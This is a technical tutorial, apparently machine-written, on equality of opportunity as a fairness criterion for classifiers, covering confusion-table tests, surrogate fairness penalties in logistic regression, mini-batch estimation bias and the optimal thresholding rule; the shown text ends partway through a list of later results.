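# Equality of opportunity as a fairness loss in logistic regression, and what it costs in accuracy

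## What equality of opportunity requires of a classifier

Equality of opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the statistical models that sort people into two classes, such as good and bad credit risks. A classifier meets it when people who deserve the good outcome are equally likely to get it whatever their group. For example, a lender's classifier satisfies equality of opportunity with respect to sex if women who would repay a loan get one at the same rate as men who would. The criterion dates from 2016, when machine learning was spreading into credit, hiring, education and criminal justice, where anti-discrimination law applies.

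A developer can try to meet equality of opportunity by adjusting a trained model's decisions or by changing how the model is trained. The second approach adds a term to the training loss that grows with the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The term's effect is easy to see in logistic regression, because the model bases each prediction on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The term usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

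### A lender's classifier

Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers. For each person, it holds a list of numbers x, such as income and existing debt, and a label Y, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if they defaulted. It also holds a sensitive attribute A, such as sex or race, coded here as 0 or 1.

Logistic regression multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the results:

s = θ·x + b

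Here θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the sum s is the score. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that Y = 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The lender sets a threshold on this probability and accepts everyone above it. The decision is written Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 for acceptance. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, show that the best threshold is one half when wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting someone. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan should set a higher threshold.

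Training chooses the weights. For one person to whom the model assigns probability p, the log loss is

−(Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p))

A repayer with p = 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total and a defaulter with the same p adds 1.61, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. Training looks for the θ and b that minimize the empirical risk, which is the average loss over everyone in the training data. The formula does not include A. If a group makes up only 5% of the data, the weights with the lowest risk can fit the other 95% well and the small group badly.

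### Four tests on one table

In this invented example, the lender receives 200 new applicants, 100 in each group. The base rate, the share of people with Y = 1, is 60% in group 0 and 40% in group 1.

| | Group 0, accepted | Group 0, rejected | Group 1, accepted | Group 1, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 45 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 9 | 31 | 6 | 54 |

A confusion table sorts the people in each group into four cells. In group 0, the 45 people who would repay and get a loan are true positives, and the 15 who would repay but get no loan are false negatives. The 9 who get a loan and default are false positives, and the 31 who would default and get no loan are true negatives. The true positive rate, TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the classifier accepts. The false positive rate, FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people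 with Y = 0 whom it accepts.

Four common fairness tests compare such quantities across groups:

- **Equality of opportunity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). Applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups.
- **Equalized odds:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 1 and y = 0. Applicants who would repay have equal chances across the groups, and so do applicants who would default.
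- **Demographic parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The lender accepts the same share of each group, whatever the labels.
- **Predictive parity:** P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1). An accepted applicant is equally likely to repay in either group.

| Test | Group 0 | Group 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | TPR 45/60 = 75% | TPR 30/40 = 75% | passes |
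| Equalized odds | TPR 75%, FPR 9/40 = 22.5% | TPR 75%, FPR 6/60 = 10% | fails |
| Demographic parity | 54/100 = 54% | 36/100 = 36% | fails |
| Predictive parity | 45/54 = 83% | 30/36 = 83% | passes |

The difference between the two TPRs is the opportunity gap, and here it is zero. The other results follow from the base rates. Predictive parity holds because good loans (45 and 30) and bad loans (9 and 6) are in the same ratio across the two groups. But group 0 has only 40 would-be defaulters and group 1 has 60, so the FPRs are 22.5% and 10%. If the lender instead accepts only 4 would-be defaulters in group 0, the FPR is 10% in both groups and equalized odds holds, but predictive parity fails, since 92% of accepted applicants repay in group 0 and 83% in group 1.

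Demographic parity still fails after that change, at 49% against 36%. A group's acceptance rate equals its base rate times its TPR, plus the remaining share times its FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their acceptance rates differ by

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

which is 0.20 × 0.65, or 13 points, in the example. The product is zero only if the base rates match or if TPR equals FPR, and a classifier with equal TPR and FPR accepts good and bad risks alike. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same result by a graphical route: the two criteria hold together only with equal base rates or a random classifier.

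Equality of opportunity is less demanding because it lets the FPR differ between groups. A quiz in Google's *Fairness* lesson has a majority group of 64 people, of whom 18 are actual positives, and a minority group of 36, of whom 9 are. The classifier accepts 6 of the 18 and 3 of the 9, a third of the actual positives in each group, so it meets equality of opportunity. It also accepts a quarter of each group overall, which meets demographic parity.

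### Where the criterion comes from

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion to machine learning in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They started from equalized odds, which requires the prediction to be independent of A given Y. With two classes, this gives one equation for Y = 1 and one for Y = 0. Because Y = 1 is often the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion, they dropped the equation for Y = 0. In lending, the remaining equation requires that people who would repay a loan have an equal chance of getting one across groups, and it places no requirement on how people who would default are treated. According to *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017), Zafar and colleagues independently proposed an equivalent criterion at about the same time, calling it disparate mistreatment.

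Hardt and colleagues wanted a criterion that a perfect classifier would always pass. A lender who could foresee every repayment would accept 60 people from group 0 and 40 from group 1, which gives a TPR of 100% in both groups but fails demographic parity. They dropped the second equation because a weaker constraint typically lets the decision maker do better, which they confirmed on FICO credit scores. The remaining criterion doesn't constrain how a classifier treats people with Y = 0. In the lending table, would-be defaulters in group 0 get loans more than twice as often as those in group 1, yet the classifier passes. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the user guide of a Python fairness library, lists this among the criterion's limits.

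### Why deleting the group from the inputs does not deliver it

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", in which a lender would simply remove A from x, because other features, alone or together, reveal the group. They call these redundant encodings. *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history. A visit to one website correlates only slightly with being female, but a long history contains many such visits, which together can reveal the group.

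Many features that each predict A weakly can together predict it well. Suppose the groups are the same size, and each feature follows a bell curve whose average differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the features are independent within each group, the best guess at A is right 54% of the time using one feature, 84% using 100, and 98% using 400. If A helps to predict Y, training will put weight on those features, and the classifier will end up nearly the same as one with A among its inputs.

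Even a score that carries no information about A could leave an opportunity gap, since ordinary training doesn't require equal true positive rates. A single threshold rejects a larger share of repayers in the group whose repayers score lower. Lenders can set a separate threshold for each group, but then they need to use A when making each decision.

### What the test needs, and what it misses

An auditor can check equality of opportunity knowing only each person's prediction, label and group. The eight numbers in the lending table are enough. The auditor doesn't need the features or the weights, so the check is possible even when the model is a trade secret. Hardt and colleagues call any such test oblivious, meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, label and group.

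Hardt and colleagues also proved that an oblivious test cannot always distinguish between scores that people would judge differently. They described two imaginary worlds. In the first, repayment rates differ by group. One feature, such as the language spoken at home, indicates a person's group, and another, such as financial activity, is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two features together, so it raises or lowers people's scores according to their group. In the second world, repayment depends on wealth alone, wealth differs between groups, and the most accurate score is simply wealth. Many people would call the first score profiling and the second legitimate. But the numbers were chosen so that score, label and group have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds, and an oblivious test depends only on that distribution, so it gives the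 same result for both scores. Hardt and colleagues concluded that a violation is grounds for investigation, but that neither passing nor failing the test is conclusive by itself.

The test also depends heavily on Y, which a real lender observes only for the applicants it accepts. As Kilbertus (2021) notes in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, a person who is denied a loan has no option to pay it back. The lender therefore cannot fill in the lending table's row for rejected applicants who would have repaid, and has to estimate its TPR from assumptions about the people it rejected.

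Where labels exist, they may record the wrong thing. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in several US states use to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica matched Florida defendants' scores with their later criminal records and published the data, which researchers have used as a fairness benchmark ever since. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that these labels are an imperfect proxy for crime, because they depend on arrest and policing practices that may be racially biased. A classifier with equal TPRs on such labels can therefore still have unequal TPRs when measured against actual reoffending.

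### When the positive label is bad news

Everything so far took Y = 1 to be the outcome that earns the benefit. Many datasets use the opposite coding, with 1 for a default or a new offence. A prediction of 1 then means that the classifier flags the person as a risk, and the flag is a harm. The people who deserve good treatment are those with Y = 0, and they fare equally when

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

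When the positive label marks a bad outcome, such as default or reoffending, equality of opportunity requires equal false positive rates (FPR), sometimes called predictive equality. Equal true positive rates (TPR) with these labels would instead mean that the classifier catches the same share of actual defaulters or reoffenders in each group.

Recoding the lending table creates an opportunity gap without changing any of the 200 decisions. Suppose Y = 1 now means default and Ŷ = 1 means rejection. The TPR becomes the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender rejects, which is 31/40 = 77.5% in group 0 and 54/60 = 90% in group 1. The standard formula therefore gives an opportunity gap of 12.5 points, where the original coding gave none. The FPR becomes the share of good applicants whom the lender rejects, which is 25% in both groups.

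In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call the reversal "a frequent source of terminological confusion". Even the founding paper is inconsistent. Hardt and colleagues give "default on loan" as an example of Y in their introduction, and "not defaulting on a loan" as the advantaged Y = 1 a page later. Their credit calculations correctly compare non-defaulters.

Others have applied the formula unchanged. Yuan and Wang (2024), in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, audited the COMPAS data with Y = 1 for defendants who reoffended and a medium or high risk rating as the positive prediction. They allowed a gap of up to 0.2 and reported that COMPAS fails "Equal Opportunity" because the rates at which it flagged people who reoffended differed by 0.23. The gap among people who did not reoffend was 0.22, which they list under predictive equality.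 This second gap is the relevant one for equality of opportunity, because a low risk rating is the advantage here, but both exceed 0.2, so COMPAS fails either way. Yuan and Wang did notice the reversal in another measure, the ratio of positive rates between the groups. COMPAS scored 1.81, above the required 0.8, but passed only because the check assumes that a positive prediction is an advantage.

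Which type of error to focus on depends on what the decision does to the person. In *Aequitas*, an auditing toolkit for public policy, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) advise attention to false negatives when an intervention is assistive, such as housing support, and to false positives when it is punitive, such as an inspection that ends in a fine.

Fairness toolkits differ in whether the user can set the positive class. IBM's AIF360 marks 0 (no new offence) as the favourable label when it loads COMPAS, but its scikit-learn-style equal opportunity difference function treats 1 as the positive class unless the user changes a setting. The equivalent function in Fairlearn always computes the TPR at Y = 1. A user whose data code reoffending as 1 must therefore first replace Y with 1 − Y and Ŷ with 1 − Ŷ. The TPR on the flipped data equals one minus the original FPR, so a gap of zero means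 that people who do not reoffend are equally likely to receive the favourable prediction in both groups.

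## Turning the requirement into a term of the training loss

Ordinary logistic regression chooses θ and b to minimize the average log loss, which does not depend on A. To make training respond to the opportunity gap, a developer minimizes a longer objective:

J(θ, b) = mean log loss + λ × R(θ, b) + ρ‖θ‖²

The fairness loss R is zero when the model treats qualified people in the two groups alike, and it grows as their treatment diverges. Qualified people are those with Y = 1, who in the lending example are the people who would repay. The fairness weight λ sets how much a unit of R counts relative to a unit of log loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary logistic regression. The last term is the ridge penalty, a small number ρ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

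Adding a penalty to the loss comes from regularization, of which ridge is the standard example. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, point out that a ridge penalty depends only on θ, while a fairness loss also depends on the data and compares whole groups. Their objective has one term for the gap in false positive rates and another for the gap in false negative rates. Since the TPR is one minus the false negative rate, equality of opportunity needs only the second term.

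Values of λ from different papers are often not comparable. Bechavod and Ligett sum the log loss over all data points instead of averaging it, so their weights are much larger. In an illustration with 5,000 data points, they use 300 and 600, which correspond to 0.06 and 0.12 in the formula above.

### Why training cannot use the gap itself

The opportunity gap, the obvious choice for R, is computed from counts, so it changes only in jumps as θ varies. In the lending table, the lender accepts 30 of the 40 repayers in group 1. If a change in θ lifts one more of them over the threshold, that group's TPR rises from 75% to 77.5%. If no repayer in the group crosses the threshold, the TPR stays the same.

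Gradient descent, the usual way to train such models, computes how the objective changes with a tiny change in each weight, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A tiny change almost never moves anyone's score across the threshold, so the gradient of the gap is zero almost everywhere, and the term would have no effect on training whatever the value of λ.

The gap is also not convex. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Any local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so a solver that reaches one has found the best answer. The log loss and the ridge penalty are both convex in θ, and adding a convex R keeps the sum convex, but adding a non-convex R can create several local minima.

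Some researchers optimize the counts directly with mixed-integer programming, which searches over discrete choices. According to Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, this is computationally heavy and scales poorly to large datasets. The more common approach replaces the gap with a surrogate, a smoother quantity that training can reduce. The main candidates compare different things:

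| Fairness loss | What it compares among qualified people | Convex in θ? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute or squared difference in mean scores | The average of s | Yes |
| Signed difference in mean scores | The average of s, keeping the sign | Yes, but it has no minimum |
| Difference in mean predicted probabilities | The average of σ(s) | No |
| Covariance of A with misclassified people's scores | How far rejected people fall below the threshold | No |
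| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | The whole distribution of σ(s) | No |

### The difference in mean scores

Bechavod and Ligett replace each person's yes-or-no decision with their score. Let d be the average feature list of group 0's qualified people minus that of group 1's. Because the score is linear in x, the difference between the two groups' mean scores is simply θ·d, and the constant b cancels. This gives two possible penalties:

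R = |θ·d|, with gradient d when θ·d is positive and −d when it is negative

R = (θ·d)², with gradient 2(θ·d)d

Both are convex, since θ·d is linear in θ and the absolute value and the square are convex functions.

Suppose the lender uses two standardized features, income and years at the current address. Among qualified people, group 0 averages 1.0 higher on income and 0.5 lower on years at the address, so d = (1.0, −0.5). The current weights are θ = (1, 0.4). Then:

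- θ·d = 1 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.8, so the squared penalty is 0.64.
- The gradient is 2 × 0.8 × (1.0, −0.5) = (1.6, −0.8).
- With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the log loss, the new weights are (1, 0.4) − 0.1 × (1.6, −0.8) = (0.84, 0.48).
- Now θ·d = 0.84 − 0.24 = 0.6, and the penalty is 0.36.

The step lowered the weight on income, which favours group 0's qualified members, and raised the weight on years at the address, which favours group 1's. Each further step would shrink θ·d by another quarter, to 0.45, then 0.34. In real training the log loss opposes this change, because income helps to predict repayment, and the weights settle where the two gradients balance.

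The gradient of the absolute penalty here stays at (1.0, −0.5) however small θ·d becomes, as long as it is positive, so each step of 0.1 lowers θ·d by 0.125. After six steps θ·d is 0.05, the seventh takes it to −0.075, and the eighth, with the gradient's sign reversed, brings it back to 0.05. Bechavod and Ligett introduced the squared version so that the penalty would have a derivative at zero. The squared version's gradient shrinks with the difference, however, so at any finite λ it usually leaves some difference in place. The absolute version can remove the difference entirely once λ is large enough, if the solver can handle the kink at zero.

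Bechavod and Ligett's 5,000-point example shows the same shift of weight in an extreme case. The classifier has two inputs: the sensitive attribute A, which matches the label 90% of the time, and another feature, which matches it 80% of the time. The two are independent given the label. Without a penalty, the best linear classifier uses only A. Among qualified people, the other feature has the same average in both groups, so the penalty falls entirely on the weight for A. When the penalty is strong enough, the classifier uses only the other feature, and its error rate rises from 10% to 20%.

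Song and colleagues study a related term that keeps the sign of the gap between groups. For equality of opportunity, it is the average of (A − q)s over qualified people, where q is group 1's share of them. This equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the groups' mean scores, group 1's minus group 0's. With A coded this way, minimising the term lowers the scores of group 1's qualified members relative to group 0's, which suits cases where group 1 is favoured. The term's gradient is the constant −q(1 − q)d.

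Because the term is linear, adding it to the log loss keeps the objective convex. But a linear function has no minimum, so the term keeps falling as the difference between the groups widens again after reaching zero. The log loss for a badly misclassified person grows by only about 1 for each unit of score, so if the linear term falls faster than the log loss rises, the objective decreases without bound. Song and colleagues calculated the upper limit on λ for a simulation of the demographic parity version and found it was 1.18. They had to confine the simulated features to a bounded box, because with unbounded features the limit would have been zero. A ridge penalty guarantees a minimum, since it grows with the square of the weights, but that minimum may be far from any useful classifier.

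### The difference in mean predicted probabilities

A score of 6 and a score of 2 both lead to acceptance at a threshold of one half, but they count very differently in a mean score. The predicted probabilities are closer, at 0.998 and 0.88. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *fairret*, a framework of fairness penalties for the software library PyTorch, therefore replace each decision in the TPR with the predicted probability:

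P₀ = average of σ(s) over qualified people in group 0, and P₁ likewise for group 1

P₀ is the exact TPR of a lender that accepts each applicant with probability σ(s), and it approximates the TPR of a lender that uses a fixed threshold. The simplest penalty is |P₀ − P₁| or its square.

The derivative of σ(s) is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which is 0.25 at a score of 0, 0.10 at a score of 2 and 0.002 at a score of 6. The gradient of P₀ − P₁ is therefore the average of σ(s)(1 − σ(s))x over group 0's qualified people minus the same average for group 1. People near the threshold get the most weight, and theirs are the decisions a small change in θ could alter. A steeper curve, such as σ(5s), approximates the true TPR more closely, but its gradient is nearly zero for more people. Buyl and colleagues note that a better approximation makes the gradient somewhat worse.

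Using probabilities makes the penalty non-convex. Suppose there is one feature and b = 0, with one qualified person at x = 1 in group 0 and another at x = 0 in group 1. The squared penalty is (σ(θ) − 0.5)², which is 0 at θ = 0, 0.145 at θ = 2 and 0.232 at θ = 4. If it were convex, its value at θ = 2 would be at most 0.116, the average of its values at θ = 0 and θ = 4.

Buyl and colleagues divide each group's rate by the overall rate and use the ratio's distance from 1 as the violation, rather than the plain difference between rates, so that a model cannot lower the penalty by shrinking every rate in proportion. With the 60 and 40 repayers of the lending table, mean probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give an overall rate of 0.72 and violations of 0.11 and 0.17. Halving all the probabilities leaves both violations unchanged. They combine the violations into one number with a smooth approximation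 of the maximum.

Penalties of this kind push the predicted probabilities of all qualified people in a group up or down by the same amount. Buyl and colleagues also propose a second kind, which penalizes the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the closest set of probabilities that satisfies the criterion. They hold that target set fixed during each gradient step, then recompute it. Ten steps of an off-the-shelf solver were enough to approximate it. The gradients of this second penalty differ from person to person and are larger for people with higher probabilities.

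### The scores of misclassified people

Equality of opportunity concerns the qualified people whom the model rejects, and a surrogate can look at them alone. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, define for each person a quantity g. It is zero unless the person is qualified and rejected, in which case it is their score, which is negative:

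g = min(0, s) if Y = 1, and g = 0 otherwise

Zafar and colleagues then compute the covariance between A and g, which is roughly the average of (A − Ā)g over everyone, where Ā is group 1's share of the data. A negative covariance means that group 1's total shortfall below the threshold, relative to its size, is larger than the other group's. They constrain the covariance to lie between −c and c, but adding λ times its absolute value to the training loss turns the constraint into a penalty. The gradient of the covariance is an average over everyone, in which each rejected qualified person contributes (A − Ā)x and everyone else contributes zero.

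The formula is based on shortfalls per member of a group, while the TPR is based on shortfalls per qualified member, so the two can disagree when base rates differ. In the lending table, the lender rejects 15 of 60 repayers in group 0 and 10 of 40 in group 1, so both TPRs are 75%. If every rejected repayer has a score of −1, the covariance is 0.0125 instead of zero. Computing the covariance over qualified people only, with group 1's share of them in place of Ā, removes the discrepancy.

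The covariance of misclassified people is not convex. The function g is the smaller of zero and a linear function, so it is concave, although the paper describes it as convex. It has a positive sign in the sum for one group and a negative sign for the other, so the total is a difference of two convex functions whether g is convex or concave. Zafar and colleagues solve the problem with a heuristic for such differences. Heuristics of this kind replace the part that makes the problem nonconvex with a linear approximation at the current θ, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat. The result may be only a local optimum. A companion paper, *Fairness Constraints* (2015), instead uses the covariance between A and the score over everybody, which is linear in θ and so easy to constrain, but it targets demographic parity.

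The same obstacle affects any surrogate that compares a convex function for each group, such as the group's average log loss. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2023), in *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning*, give a small counterexample: x² and 2x² − x are both convex, but their difference, x − x², is not. The difference in mean scores avoids the problem because the difference of two linear functions is linear.

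*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) shows how to keep a constrained version convex. It uses demographic parity as its example, but the same algebra works for the TPR. The gap TPR₀ − TPR₁ equals TPR₀ + FNR₁ − 1, where FNR₁ is group 1's false negative rate, so apart from the constant it is a sum of counts with positive weights. Replacing each count with a convex curve makes the sum convex, so requiring the gap to be at most ε becomes a convex constraint. Requiring the gap to be at least −ε needs a concave curve instead. Using one curve for both requirements makes one of them non-convex.

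### Matching whole distributions

Two groups' qualified people can have the same mean predicted probability and still have different TPRs. Suppose the two qualified people in group 0 both have predicted probabilities of 0.7, and the two in group 1 have 0.5 and 0.9. Both means are 0.7, so a penalty on the difference between the means is zero. A lender with a threshold of 0.6 accepts both people in group 0 but only one in group 1.

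Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, penalize the difference between the entire distributions. Their measure, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They estimate it from pairs of people. A kernel κ gives each pair a similarity, which is 1 for equal predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

κ(p, p′) = exp(−(p − p′)²/(2w²))

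R = log(average κ within group 0) + log(average κ within group 1) − 2 log(average κ across the groups)

The number w sets how quickly the similarity falls. Liu and colleagues give the version for demographic parity, which compares everyone's predictions. For equality of opportunity, the averages include only qualified people. With w = 0.2, the four people above have average similarities of 1 within group 0, 0.57 within group 1 and 0.61 across the groups. R is then 0 − 0.57 + 1 = 0.43, so this penalty detects a difference between the groups that doesn't show up in their means.

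A gradient step pulls the two groups' predictions together and pushes predictions within each group apart. These effects reach θ multiplied by σ(s)(1 − σ(s))x. The objective is not convex. With one qualified person in each group, R reduces to (p − p′)²/w², which is the squared difference in probabilities again. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, find that a closely related family of kernel penalties is also non-convex, even for linear models. They also point out that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of people, because the penalty is computed over pairs. With 10,000 qualified people, each step involves about 100 million ordered pairs.

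Liu and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped distributions, their measure is never larger than the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence, and argue that it therefore gives tighter guarantees. It doesn't follow that their measure tracks the TPR gap at a particular threshold more closely than a simpler penalty would.

### Training on all the data at once

Using the squared difference in mean scores as the fairness loss adds very little code to logistic regression. In the code below, X holds the features, excluding A.

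```
d = mean of x where Y=1 and A=0, minus mean of x where Y=1 and A=1
theta = 0, b = 0
repeat until the objective stops falling:
    p       = sigmoid(X·theta + b)
    g_loss  = average over everyone of (p - Y)·x
    g_fair  = 2·(theta·d)·d
    theta   = theta - step·(g_loss + lambda·g_fair + 2·rho·theta)
    b       = b - step·average(p - Y)
```

The sensitive attribute appears only in the first line. The finished model uses only θ, b and x to make a decision, so it is attribute-blind. The vector d never changes, so the program computes it once. The objective is convex, so a standard solver finds the same minimum as plain gradient descent, and does so faster. Song and colleagues suggest L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to estimate how the objective curves.

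For a penalty on probabilities or distributions, the program must recompute R from the current predictions at each step. Libraries such as PyTorch compute the gradient automatically, so the developer only needs to write the formula.

Some methods change the training loop without adding a smooth penalty. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, give each group its own weight in the log loss and adjust the weights after each step, raising those of disadvantaged groups and lowering those of advantaged groups. They found that fairness sometimes requires negative weights. The adjustment uses the actual error rates, which it can do because it doesn't require their derivatives with respect to θ. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) similarly divides training between two players in a game. One sets the penalty weights from the true counts, and the other updates the model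 using smooth substitutes.

### Training on small batches

Developers with large datasets usually compute each training step from a mini-batch, a random sample of the training data. This works for the log loss because its average over a random batch equals, in expectation, its average over the full dataset. A fairness loss is harder to estimate this way because it depends on the qualified members of the smaller group, and a batch may contain very few of them.

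In Song and colleagues' credit data, 6.7% of the 150,000 borrowers became seriously delinquent, and only 2.2% of the delinquent borrowers, about 217 people, were under 25. Song and colleagues code delinquency as Y = 1, so their fairness term compares how often the model correctly identifies delinquent borrowers in the two age groups. About 83% of random batches of 128 would contain no delinquent borrowers under 25, and a batch of 1,024 would contain about 1.5 on average. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by training on the full data.

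Even when a batch contains both groups, the estimate is too high on average. Suppose the qualified people's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group and the true difference in means is zero. In a batch with 10 qualified people from one group and 2 from the other, the squared difference will average 1/10 + 1/2 = 0.6 by chance alone, nearly as large as the 0.64 in the worked example, where the difference was real. This excess grows with the spread of the scores, so its gradient shrinks the weights, like an extra ridge penalty of λ times the excess. Rychener and colleagues proved more generally that a penalty on the distance between two groups' predictions, computed from a finite sample, overstates the true penalty on average.

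Larger batches shrink the excess. Buyl and colleagues trained on mini-batches but warn that batches that are too small give poor estimates of the groups' rates. *MIFair* (2026) also estimates its penalty from mini-batches and requires them to be large and include every subgroup.

There are several ways round the bias:

- **Compute d from all the data.** With the squared difference in mean scores, the developer can take the log loss from a batch and still use the exact fairness gradient 2(θ·d)d. This works for logistic regression because the score is linear in x.
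- **Use a term that is a plain average.** The signed linear term adds up one contribution per person, so its batch estimate is unbiased if q and the share of qualified people come from the full data.
- **Leave out the pairs that cause the bias.** Rychener and colleagues' estimator doesn't compare any person with themselves. It needs at least two people from each group, so they let a batch grow until it has them, and then reweight the log loss to correct for the varying batch size. For equality of opportunity, the two must be qualified people.

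Rychener and colleagues tested the last method against the biased version on a simulated regression problem with a small neural network. With batches of 4, the biased version stopped improving after about 500 samples, at a relatively high loss, while with batches of 50 it was still improving after 4,000. The unbiased version did well with batches of 4.

Similar results exist for logistic regression, though for demographic parity. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) trained on Adult, a US census dataset used to predict high incomes, with batches of 1 to 64. Its own method, which provably converges with small batches, nearly matched its full-data results with batches of 4. The three rival methods couldn't beat a naive baseline with batches of 1. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) tested batches of 2 and 8 on Adult and also found that methods without unbiased gradients lost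 their full-data performance.

Another option is to draw more people from the smaller group. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) tests batch balancing with several fairness penalties on Adult and COMPAS. However, non-uniform sampling also changes the log loss, because each batch then gives an unbiased gradient of a reweighted loss instead of the original, as *FairBatch* (2020) explains. Dividing each person's log loss by the ratio of their selection probability to their probability under uniform sampling restores the original loss.

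Finally, a model can be fair within every batch and unfair overall. Suppose one batch has 9 qualified people from group 0 and 1 from group 1, and the model accepts them all. Another has 1 from group 0 and 9 from group 1, and the model rejects them all. The TPRs match in each batch, but over both batches they are 90% and 10%. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), which limits the gap in every batch, proves a bound on the overall gap. The bound includes a correction for differences in group proportions between batches, which is zero when the proportions are constant.

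## The decision rule the loss aims at, and when training reaches it

Every surrogate is a substitute for the same objective, the error rate plus a penalty on the opportunity gap. Gradient descent can't minimize that objective directly, but the classifier that minimizes it has a simple formula. A developer can use the formula to check whether a given fairness loss leads to that classifier.

### The best rule for error plus gap

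Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the rule, and Song and colleagues restated it in November 2026. Up to a constant, both minimize

½ × error rate + λ × m(1 − m) × (TPR₁ − TPR₀)

Here group 1 is the favoured group, and m is its share of all qualified people. The factors ½ and m(1 − m) only set the scale of λ. For people with a particular set of features x, two probabilities matter:

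- η is the probability that such a person is qualified (Y = 1).
- q is the probability that such a person, if qualified, belongs to group 1. (The linear term above used q for the overall share, which is m here.)

Rejecting such a person is a mistake with probability η, so it costs η/2. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − η, so it costs (1 − η)/2, and it also moves the two TPRs. If π is the base rate of the whole population, accepting one person out of N adds on average ηq/(πm) × 1/N to TPR₁ and η(1 − q)/(π(1 − m)) × 1/N to TPR₀. The difference, multiplied by m(1 − m), is (η/π)(q − m) × 1/N. The error costs carry the same factor 1/N, which cancels, so accepting is cheaper when

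η/2 > (1 − η)/2 + λ(η/π)(q − m)

This rearranges to the rule:

η × [1 − (λ/π)(q − m)] > ½

With λ = 0 it is the ordinary rule, which accepts anyone more likely than not to be qualified.

In the Adult dataset, about 25% of people are high earners, and about 85% of the high earners are men. With men as group 1, π = 0.25 and m = 0.85, and we set λ = 0.05. If A is an input to the classifier, q is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, and the rule uses one threshold per group. If A is not an input, q lies between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person.

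| Person | q | Value in brackets | Threshold on η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man, A visible | 1 | 0.97 | 0.515 |
| Features as common among qualified men as qualified women | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Features more common among qualified women | 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.467 |
| A woman, A visible | 0 | 1.17 | 0.427 |

The best attribute-blind rule therefore still depends on group membership, as predicted from the other features. Two people with the same probability of being high earners, η = 0.48, can get different decisions because one has features more typical of qualified women.

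The thresholds are far apart even though λ is small. Doubled, the objective is the error rate plus 2 × 0.05 × 0.1275 = 0.01275 times the gap, so closing a 10-point gap offsets a loss of only 0.13 points of accuracy. But lowering the women's threshold loses little accuracy for each point of the gap it closes. Few of the qualified people are women, so accepting one more qualified woman raises her group's TPR almost six times as much as accepting one more qualified man raises his.

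Under equality of opportunity, the best rule corrects the threshold in proportion to a person's η, whereas under demographic parity the correction is the same for every η. The difference arises because accepting someone who is unlikely to be qualified hardly affects the TPR.

Menon and Williamson derived the rule by treating fairness as the problem of guessing a qualified person's group from the classifier's decision, with acceptance taken to mean group 1 and rejection group 0. The opportunity gap equals one minus twice the average of the two groups' error rates in this guess. When the TPRs are equal, the guess is no better than chance. When the gap is reversed, the guess is worse than chance, and a signed penalty scores the classifier as better than a fair one. Menon and Williamson call such a classifier an anti-classifier and guard against it by limiting the gap in both directions. Each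 limit has its own Lagrange multiplier, and λ is the difference between the two, so it is negative when group 0 is the favoured group.

Later work has widened the result:

- Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues (2019) proved that the best classifier with exactly equal TPRs also applies one threshold per group, and gave a formula for the thresholds.
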